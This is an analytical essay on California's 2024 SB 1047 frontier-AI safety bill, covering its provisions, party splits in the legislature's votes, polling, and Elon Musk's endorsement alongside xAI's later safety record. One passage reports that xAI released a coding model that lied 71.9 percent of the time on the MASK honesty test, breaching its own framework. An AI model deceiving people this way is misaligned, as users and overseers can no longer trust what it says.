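# How SB 1047 scrambled partisan and ideological alignments in AI politics

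## What SB 1047 proposed and how people expected the sides to form

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required the companies that build the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and put their precautions in writing, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them if they were careless and harm followed. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

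In September 2024, *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*, an article on the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context, reported that SB 1047 was "upending the usual coalitions." Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Donald Trump, both opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, labor groups and the National Organization for Women supported it. Whether these alliances were surprising depends on what the bill required and who had to comply.

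### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models," defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations) and more than $100 million worth of computing at average cloud prices. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, that is, trained it further on new data, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

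*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, put the bill's computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power behind any existing model. At the end of August, there was still no model that had reached the cost threshold either, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The bill's direct burden would have fallen on the next models from a handful of companies.

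The bill aimed at "critical harms," of which it listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

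Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to describe the developer's planned tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From January 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as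 the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves).

The attorney general was the bill's main enforcer and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the state, including concerns about models too small for the bill's other rules. It required owners of very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

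SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, for researchers and startups that could not afford such machines. The bill ordered only a plan for the cluster, and even that depended on money from a later budget. Still, CalCompute gave the bill something to offer people who were not especially worried about bioweapons. The bill had three outside sponsors, which in California are organizations that help write and promote a bill. Two of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, stressed the dangers of powerful models. The third was Economic Security California, a progressive group. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the group's director on a market dominated by a few corporations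 and on what a public cloud could do for medicine.

### From February to September 2024

The whole contest took just under eight months, though Wiener had floated a framework, SB 294, the previous September.

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 and announces it the next day |
| April 2 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears the bill |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
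| June 18 | The Assembly privacy committee takes it up, with a first large set of amendments |
| August 15 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with a second large set |
| August 28–29 | The Assembly passes it, and the Senate agrees to the amended text |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |

An earlier version of the bill let developers escape most of its duties by certifying, before training a model, that it had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee's June amendments removed the exemption, so every covered model carried duties. They also made outside audits compulsory and limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's own control, which mattered to people who release or download open models.

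The larger concessions came in August, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve rules written by an existing agency. Company officers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent risk of it. "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe became "reasonable care," the ordinary negligence standard, which is based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

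Some of the amendments responded to a July 23 letter from Anthropic (2024), the maker of the Claude models, offering to support the bill if it was changed. The amendments did not satisfy other critics. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said they were "more about optics than substance," according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). On the day of the amendments, eight California Democrats in the US House urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him.

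### What ordinary politics predicted

Democrats held the governorship and more than two thirds of the seats in each house, so they could pass or kill the bill without Republican votes. Any serious fight over it was likely to divide Democrats from one another as well as from Republicans.

Congress had passed none of the main federal AI proposals reviewed in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), including one from the Republican senator John Thune and a joint framework from the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, but a successor could cancel it, and a presidential election was under way. Wiener's office cited both the paralysis in Congress and the order's uncertain future as reasons for California to act. By July, Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation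 until after the election, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. A state bill that covered most of the leading developers was therefore about as close to a national AI law as the country was going to get that year.

Americans can usually predict the sides on economic questions, with Democrats and unions favoring regulation and Republicans and business opposing it. The list of SB 1047's supporters and opponents that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in June largely fit this pattern. The service employees' union and the progressive network Indivisible supported the bill. The state Chamber of Commerce, the manufacturers, the National Federation of Independent Business and TechNet opposed it, as did even the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for firms that put up roadwork barriers. The unusual names were the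 AI safety groups and few small startups among the supporters.

Another bill in the same session, aimed at discrimination by AI systems, drew the usual industry opposition on a larger scale. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that nearly 100 companies from many industries fought it, including Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. TechEquity, which had worked with privacy, labor and human rights groups, lobbied for the bill, but it failed.

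Surveys gave reasons both to believe and to doubt the forecast that the sides would form by party. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared answers from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were consistently less willing to regulate AI than Democratic ones, but the two groups differed less on what AI would do. They seem to have disagreed more about government than about the technology. The gap over regulation also showed signs of shrinking, and by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported government regulation of AI. These were local officials answering general questions, so their answers are weak evidence of how a legislator would vote on training thresholds. They do suggest that a Republican could back an AI bill without breaking with the party's voters or its record.

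Partisan attitudes toward AI could also shift quickly. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily national survey, found higher support for developing AI among Republicans than Democrats starting in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress. One hypothesis is that partisans warm to a powerful technology when their own side is in charge of it. If so, the parties' attitudes during the SB 1047 fight could change with the party in power.

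### An early count of the sides

In October 2024, Chun and colleagues were among the first to set the two camps side by side. Their appendix lists leading supporters and opponents, and they wrote in the caption that the split "does not follow traditional dividing lines." Their list appears below, grouped by type and with one mistake marked.

| | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Scott Wiener | Nancy Pelosi; Representative Ro Khanna; San Francisco mayor London Breed |
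| Researchers and academics | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig, Dan Hendrycks; signers of the "Call to Lead" letter | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, academics at Caltech |
| AI companies | Anthropic; OpenAI (wrongly listed) | Meta, Google |
| Nonprofits | Center for AI Safety | AI Alliance |
| Others | Elon Musk; Hollywood actors and unions | A group of investors, entrepreneurs and academics |

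OpenAI opposed the bill. Context reported that OpenAI, like Meta and Google, wrote to California lawmakers against it, and Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) quoted OpenAI's warning that the bill could "stifle innovation." The list also misnames Wiener as "Anthony" and describes Pelosi as a senator, but its error about OpenAI matters more. Three of the four big developers opposed the bill, and the fourth, Anthropic, had offered only cautious support. The split among companies was therefore much smaller than the list implies, and much closer to what a cynic would have predicted.

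The paper also describes politicians "across both parties" as divided, but all four politicians it lists are Democrats, so the list shows a split within one party and provides no evidence about Republicans. The best evidence that the bill divided usual allies comes from the researchers. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the same line of work, yet they ended up on opposite sides.

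### Four explanations for a person's stance

The positions that need explaining are those that a person's party or usual stance on regulation would not predict. Party, general view of regulation, economic interest and belief about catastrophic risk might each account for where someone stood. These explanations often overlap, since people tend to find dangers less plausible when the remedy would cost them money. The most informative cases are therefore those where the explanations predict different positions.

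If party had decided positions on the bill, Democrats should have supported its Democratic author and Republicans should have opposed him. The letter from the eight House Democrats is evidence against this explanation, and so is Assembly Republican Devon Mathis's remark to colleagues that Big Tech should play by "some kind of a rule." But a few defectors don't disprove it, and only the full roll calls can show how many there were.

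Using people's general views of regulation to predict their positions gives different results for business-minded Democrats and for Republicans who distrust large technology companies. Many observers evidently reasoned this way. The Washington Examiner's *What to know about regulation bill splitting California tech community* called Musk a surprise supporter because he is "usually not a fan of regulation." Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the same reasoning to the other side when he said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever was in it. But people can support one kind of regulation and oppose another. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group, opposed SB 1047 but told Goldman that he would love to see regulation of deepfake pornography. Many opponents wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves,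 an objection that Newsom also raised in his veto.

Economic interest could lead a company to oppose or support the bill. Developers of covered models would have paid for audits and faced lawsuits, but a large company can absorb compliance costs that would cripple a small rival. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the biggest developers, a form of regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they govern. Those developers mostly fought the bill. Startups below the threshold also had a stake, because many build on open models that larger companies release. Since economic interest can explain either position, it is a useful explanation only if one says beforehand which way a given person's interest runs. For politicians, the interest may be local. The political scientist Christian Grose described Wiener to the Los Angeles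 Times as "cross pressured" in San Francisco, between experts who warned of danger and constituents whose paychecks came from AI.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, told Context that the central question was whether AI systems of the near future could cause the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. This would explain why eminent researchers with similar careers disagreed, and why party was a poor guide to their positions. But people who worried about catastrophe did not always support the bill. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifteen months later, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and Amodei, who had said in June 2024 that regulation of this kind was premature,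 had only just given the bill qualified support.

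## How legislators and voters divided by party

State legislators mostly divided by party on SB 1047. In the final floor votes in the two houses, 92 of the 103 votes cast followed party lines, with Democrats for the bill and Republicans against it. Eight Democrats voted no and three Republicans voted yes. These votes are a better test of whether the bill scrambled the parties than statements by Musk, Pelosi and the researchers, because legislators had to vote or visibly decline to, while the others chose to speak up.

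| Floor vote (2024) | For–against (not voting) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 21 | 32–1 (7) | see below | see below |
| Assembly, August 28 | 48–16 (15) | 46–7 (9) | 2–9 (6) |
| Senate, August 29 | 30–9 (1) | 29–1 (1) | 1–8 (0) |

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists the August 28 roll call by name but not by party, so the Assembly figures come from matching each name to the member's party at the time. The Assembly then had 62 Democrats, 17 Republicans and one vacant seat. The party figures for the final Senate vote are partly inferred from the chamber's makeup at the time, 31 Democrats and nine Republicans. Josh Becker was the only Democrat to vote no and Scott Wilk the only Republican to vote yes, so the other eight no votes came from the remaining Republicans, and the one senator who did not vote was a Democrat.

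One of those eight Republicans, Marie Alvarado-Gil, was a Democrat until she changed parties on August 8. Anyone using a list of senators from before that date would wrongly count two Democratic no votes instead of one.

### The lopsided vote in May

The Senate's first vote on SB 1047, 32–1, does not establish that the bill had support from both parties. The *Votes* page on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, gives the totals without names. The Senate had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans in May, so the same result could have come from every Democrat voting yes, one Republican voting no and the other seven not voting.

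Some evidence suggests that at least one Republican voted yes in the Senate in May. In a press release on August 28, the day before the final Senate vote, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice praised "the bipartisan floor vote in both houses", and the May vote was the Senate's only floor vote on the bill by then. But Encode Justice was a sponsor of the bill, and a single Republican vote would have been enough to justify the word "bipartisan".

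The committee counts suggest that many Republicans were not voting on the bill. FastDemocracy, another bill tracker, lists counts of 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0 in three Senate committees in April and May on its page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly's committees then passed the bill 8–0 in June, 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August.

The parties differed even in committees that recorded no votes against the bill. When the Senate Appropriations Committee passed it on May 16, all five Democrats voted yes and neither Republican voted, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly privacy committee split the same way on June 18, with eight Democrats in favor and three Republicans absent, as LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows. All five of those Republicans voted no on the floor in August. Their earlier failure to vote probably reflected opposition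 more than consent, although some may have made up their minds over the summer.

The two Republicans on Senate Appropriations voted yes once, on May 6, but that vote was procedural and does not show that they supported the bill. LegiScan describes it as placing the bill on the suspense file, where the committee holds expensive bills until it decides on them together.

### Why the published counts differ

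The official counts for the August votes are 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, but other sources give different numbers. For the Assembly, Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, and Wiener's office reported 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. For the Senate, Wiener's office reported 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

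Reported vote counts for SB 1047 differ mainly because California legislators can add or change their votes after the first count. A bill needs a majority of all the seats in each house, which is 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Once SB 1047 had 41 ayes in the Assembly, the chair could announce that it had passed. Fourteen more members then voted. If nobody switched sides, seven of them voted yes and seven voted no. In the Senate, one more aye came in after Wiener's office had released its count.

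The 49–15 count is harder to explain. It totals 64 votes, as the official count does, so one member switching from yes to no could explain the difference. But the Journal records such changes for other bills on the same day, including one by Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, and none for SB 1047. Wiener's office may have miscounted.

The different counts also gave different impressions of how close the vote was. ABC News reported that the bill "squeaked by," which was fair when it had 41 votes, the minimum it needed. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, used the 49–15 count and described the bill as passing fairly smoothly. In the final count, 46 Democrats voted for it, so it would have passed without any Republicans. It is unclear whether the first 41 votes included any Republicans, because the Journal lists only the final votes.

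### The Democrats who held back

Although a Democrat wrote the bill, seven of the 62 Assembly Democrats voted against it and nine did not vote. The seven who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas, Avelino Valencia and Irwin.

Two of those nine, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were out sick. Ortega had voted for the bill in committee in June, so it would be a mistake to count her as an opponent. The other seven were Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. All seven were at the Capitol that day and have recorded votes on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047. Nguyen was presiding at the time, but she had voted on other bills from the chair that afternoon. Members who had stepped out of the room could have added their votes later. Most of the seven likely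 preferred not to take a side, but because the bill needed a fixed number of ayes, not voting had the same effect as voting no.

Abstentions like these are common among California Democrats. On the same day, eight Democrats who were present did not vote on AB 2347, which gave tenants more time to answer an eviction lawsuit, and none voted against it. Democrats vote no much less often. In a sample of 21 other votes from that day's Journal, each with at least eight noes, Democrats cast only three noes, and never more than one on the same bill, compared with seven on SB 1047. Most Democrats supported SB 1047, but far more of them openly opposed it than was usual in the Assembly.

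This dissent came late. Irwin voted yes in the privacy committee in June and no on the floor in August. Becker voted yes in Senate Appropriations in May and no in the final vote. Neither necessarily changed their mind, since a yes vote in committee can mean only that a member is willing to let a bill advance. Still, changes to the text do not easily explain Irwin's two votes, because the large amendments made between them mostly softened the bill. The campaign against it had also grown over the summer. The letter from the House Democrats would have made it easier for a Democrat in Sacramento to vote no, though there is no direct evidence that it influenced Irwin or Becker.

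Local ties to the technology industry were a poor guide to how members voted. Becker and Low both represented parts of Silicon Valley, but so did Marc Berman, who voted yes. Berman's Assembly district included Palo Alto and Mountain View and overlapped with Becker's. Both of San Francisco's Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, also voted yes, while Bains, who came from the oil and farming city of Bakersfield, voted no. Economic interest may still have mattered to individual members, through donors or employers in their districts.

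Becker did support some AI regulation. He wrote SB 942, which required providers of large generative AI systems to offer the public a tool for detecting the systems' output and to mark that output. The bill was before the Assembly on the same afternoon as SB 1047.

### The three Republicans who voted yes

SB 1047's author and three coauthors were all Democrats, so LegiScan labels it a partisan bill. Wiener's office accurately called both August votes bipartisan, but only two of 17 Republicans in the Assembly and one of nine in the Senate voted for the bill.

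Devon Mathis, from the Central Valley, was the clearest case, because he argued for the bill on the floor. He wanted some rule for large technology companies and worried about attacks that would cut off electricity and water. A Republican can argue for protecting infrastructure without embracing regulation in general. Mathis was not a habitual ally of the Democrats, and he voted no 18 times in the sample of 21 votes. One of his two ayes went to AB 3048, which would have made web browsers offer users a way to opt out of the sale of their data. Two votes are limited evidence, but they fit a suspicion of technology companies in particular.

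Marie Waldron, the other Assembly Republican who voted yes, crossed over more often, voting with most Democrats on eight of the same 21 bills. Her vote on SB 1047 is therefore less surprising and weaker evidence about AI politics. Wilk, a former leader of the Senate Republicans, was the only Republican senator to vote yes.

Mathis, Waldron and Wilk were all in their last months in the legislature. Departing members have less reason to worry about a primary challenge or about business groups that will remember a vote, which may have freed the three to support the bill. That can't be the whole explanation, since Assemblyman Jim Patterson was also leaving and voted no. Still, no Republican who expected to be back in Sacramento the following year supported SB 1047 in either August floor vote.

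Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 two days before the Assembly vote, but his endorsement did not win over the Republican Party. Nine Assembly Republicans voted no, and six, including their leader, James Gallagher, did not vote. All six voted on the neighboring bills, so they seem to have abstained on SB 1047 by choice.

Votes on two other AI bills show that Republicans did not oppose all AI regulation. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive deepfakes about elections. The Assembly voted on AB 2655, SB 942 and SB 1047 within a few hours, and the parties lined up differently on each. The table again comes from matching the names in the Journal to parties.

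| Assembly vote, August 28 | Democrats for–against (not voting) | Republicans for–against (not voting) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942, labeling and detecting AI content | 58–0 (4) | 15–0 (2) |
| AB 2655, election deepfakes on platforms | 59–0 (3) | 0–8 (9) |
| SB 1047, safety of frontier models | 46–7 (9) | 2–9 (6) |

Nearly all Republicans supported SB 942, an AI mandate. None voted for AB 2655, which touched on political speech, while Democrats stayed united. SB 1047 was the only one of the three bills that members of both parties voted against. Legislators' general views of regulation cannot explain all three results, because the same people voted for one set of duties on AI companies and against another within an hour. The specific duties, and who objected to them, evidently mattered more. On SB 1047, the Democrats behaved unusually. It was ordinary in state politics for Republicans to oppose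 a bill that the Chamber of Commerce and the manufacturers were also fighting.

### What voters wanted

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both commissioned polls, but they disagreed about how to describe the bill. Opponents published a poll whose question was, in Astral Codex Ten's view, slanted against the bill. The two sides then worked out a wording together, and Californians polled with it favored the bill by 62 percent to 25.

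That joint poll is the best measure of public opinion on the bill, but it is less informative about party than the bill's supporters suggested. Astral Codex Ten, which backed the bill, reports strong support among Democrats, Republicans, young people, older people and tech workers, but gives no percentages, sample size or dates. Wiener's office, which also wanted the bill to become law, wrote of "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in repeated polling and added that tech workers were more favorable than the general public.

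The overall figure does not show whether voters divided by party. Republicans were about a quarter of California's registered voters in 2024, so the 25 percent who opposed the bill could all have been Republicans. If Republican voters had supported the bill at the same rate as Republican legislators, about one in nine, nearly 80 percent of everyone else would have had to support it for the total to reach 62 percent. That rate is high, but it is close to the rate among Democratic legislators, 75 of whom voted yes in August out of 93, or 81 percent.

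The survey of local officials offers some independent support for the claim about Republican voters, since most Republicans in it already favored regulating AI. If elected Republicans supported the general idea, it would be odd for Republican voters to be as hostile to SB 1047 as the party's legislators were. Republican voters were most likely considerably more favorable to the bill than those legislators, but we can't tell how much more without the figures by party.

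The legislature's overall vote closely matched the public's answers in the poll. Across the two August votes, 66 percent of all members voted yes, 21 percent voted no and 13 percent did not vote. In the poll, 62 percent were in favor, 25 percent were against and 13 percent took neither side. The match is partly a coincidence, since the legislature's result depended on how many seats the Democrats held. Democrats cast 75 of the 78 yes votes, while the public majority included many people from both parties, if Astral Codex Ten is right.

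People who answer a poll hear a short description of a bill, often for the first time, and face no consequences for their answers. Legislators, by contrast, had by August been hearing from companies, unions, researchers and members of Congress for months, and each would have to defend a vote to at least some of them. A 37-point lead in a poll of this kind shows that the idea appealed to people when someone explained it, but not that many of them would have punished a legislator for voting the other way. The Democrats who voted no or stayed silent seem to have judged that few would.

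## Elon Musk's endorsement

On Monday, August 26, 2024, two days before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, Elon Musk wrote on X that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill." He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* includes the rest of the post, in which he said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, as he would for any technology that might endanger the public. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) reported that he also called supporting it a "bitter pill." He added that his own AI company, xAI, was mostly in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too."

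Six weeks earlier, Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president. Three days after that, he announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas. He blamed a new California law that stopped school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a change in a child's gender identity. He and Scott Wiener had clashed over that law. By endorsing SB 1047, Musk was asking the same legislature that had passed the school law to regulate his own industry. Wiener told KQED that Musk was "not a fan of me" and that the feeling was mutual, but that his support for SB 1047 fit his long history on AI safety.

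Musk's endorsement of the bill fit less well with his choice of candidate. In June, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) reported that the bill's backers wanted a state law in case Trump won and undid federal AI policy. By late August, Musk supported both Trump and the bill. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

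### Ten years of warnings

Musk's claim of 20 years is hard to check, but his well-known public warnings go back about ten years. In 2014, he told an audience at MIT that building artificial intelligence was like "summoning the demon." The next year he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and recruited its chief scientist, according to *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024). He left OpenAI's board in 2018.

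Musk had asked state politicians for AI regulation before. In July 2017, he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a rare case where government should act before the harm occurred. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, replied that he was surprised Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they would be dealing with. At the time, Musk was not yet a Republican ally and had no AI company competing with OpenAI.

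In March 2023, Musk signed a Future of Life Institute open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and he announced it in July. A pause would have kept OpenAI from training a more powerful model while Musk hired staff and bought chips.

### Dan Hendrycks's two roles

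Musk also had a personal connection to the bill through Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, whose Center for AI Safety sponsored it via its lobbying arm. TIME reported that in 2021, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, Hendrycks had predicted in an online forum that Musk would return to the effort to build safe AI in 2023. Musk did, and xAI took on Hendrycks as an adviser that year.

Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, was helping to write rules for all AI developers. He had little to gain from xAI because it pays him a symbolic $1 and he holds no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile from an AI conference in Singapore. Critics focused on his investment in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for finding weaknesses in AI models. They alleged a conflict of interest because the bill would require outside audits, Fortune (2024) reported. Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing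 company and never would be, but that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Astral Codex Ten put the stake's value at about $20 million.

The blog's author also guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. That is plausible, since Musk rarely comments on state bills and Hendrycks could explain this one to him. But even if the guess is right, it does more to explain how Musk heard about the bill than why he agreed with it.

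### Belief, rivalry and cost

The best evidence that Musk believed what he said is that he was already making the argument to governors of both parties in 2017, six years before he founded xAI and had a commercial reason to make it. The "probably" in his 2024 post also suggests that he was acting against some of his other preferences, since someone who only wanted to hurt a competitor would have had no need to hedge.

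xAI's conduct is the main evidence against this explanation. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and a fuller version in August, six months late. The August version barred xAI from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure that Hendrycks's center helped to create. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. The Information reported the violation in the week that Newsom signed SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large developers follow their own published safety policies.

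xAI (2025) described scenarios in which people lose control of AI as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" in the framework it published to comply with SB 53. Musk, its founder, had been warning about such scenarios for a decade. In July 2026, a panel of outside experts gave xAI an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. Musk had donated to the institute years earlier, so it is hard to dismiss the grade as the work of his enemies.

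Musk may have sincerely wanted regulation even if xAI was careless. If he thought competition was pushing every developer, including xAI, to cut corners, it made sense to ask for a law binding all of them, and xAI's record would show why it was needed. But he did not support later laws of the same kind, as that reasoning would have led him to do.

The timing of Musk's endorsement fits his rivalry with OpenAI. He sued the company in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, dropped the case in June and sued again on August 5. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 became public on August 21, and Musk endorsed the bill five days later, which put him on the side of caution while OpenAI was opposing a safety bill.

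The bill would have been a poor way to harm OpenAI, though, because it applied the same rules to every developer above the same thresholds, and xAI was about to cross them. Hetzner noted that xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and Grok 3, which xAI trained there and released in February 2025, very probably passed the computing threshold. Moving to Texas would not have exempted xAI, because Wiener intended the bill to cover any developer doing business in California. If anything, audits and paperwork would have been a greater burden for a new company than for Google. Rivalry may have made the endorsement more enjoyable for Musk, but it cannot explain his years of warnings before xAI existed.

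Low compliance costs cannot explain why Musk supported SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, because those companies could afford to comply as well as xAI could. xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024, and the maximum first penalty for a model just over the bill's cost threshold was less than 0.2 percent of that sum, though a lawsuit after a catastrophe could have cost far more.

Musk did little to support SB 1047 beyond posting his endorsement. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which tracks companies' positions on AI laws, lists only that post for xAI. Anthropic, by comparison, sent Wiener detailed amendments and then wrote to the governor. Musk most likely backed the bill out of conviction, but how little he did for it suggests that this conviction ranked well below his other concerns.

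### What the endorsement changed

Musk's endorsement was useful to SB 1047's supporters mainly because it helped them answer opponents in Silicon Valley, who had presented the bill as the work of Democrats who distrusted technology and wanted to slow it down. Astral Codex Ten expressed more excitement about Musk than about any other endorser, because nobody could plausibly call the head of Tesla and SpaceX an enemy of progress or a friend of intrusive government. Musk would also have to obey the bill himself, which made it harder to argue that no serious developer could operate under its terms.

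This argument was aimed at engineers, investors and journalists. It mattered less in Sacramento, where the bill did not need Republican votes and Newsom had no obvious reason to oblige Musk, who was campaigning for Trump and moving his companies out of California.

Republicans had more reason to listen, but only three of the 26 in the legislature voted for the bill that week. Those votes are not a fair measure of Musk's full influence, because he wrote only one hedged post at the end of a long lobbying campaign, and there is no sign that he called any legislators. He could clearly sway Republican politicians, at least in Washington, when he campaigned harder. In December 2024, House Republican leaders dropped a federal spending bill after he attacked it in more than a hundred posts in a single day. He made no comparable effort for AI safety.

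### Musk in Washington and xAI in court

From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's project to cut federal spending and staff. He had better access to a Republican president than any other prominent supporter of SB 1047, yet there is no public sign that he used it to press for rules on frontier models. In June he broke with Trump over a budget bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but Musk objected to the bill's cost.

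Musk's company, meanwhile, kept quiet about state laws on catastrophic risk and sued over two other state laws. The positions on frontier AI laws in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's two reviews.

| State law | What it covers | Musk's or xAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Musk endorsed it |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Safety policies of frontier developers | No public stance |
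| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | No public stance |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Safety of frontier models | No public stance |
| AB 2013, California (2024) | Public summaries of training data | xAI sued in December 2025 |
| SB 24-205, Colorado (2024) | Discrimination by AI systems | xAI sued in April 2026 |

Newsom signed AB 2013 the day before he vetoed SB 1047. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their data instead of suing, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law, points out. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case went on, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely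 to win. xAI argued its appeal on November 18, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

In the Colorado case, xAI objected to a law that requires developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) reported xAI's claim that the state was trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems." Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on its side, and a senior official denounced laws that force companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation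 before.

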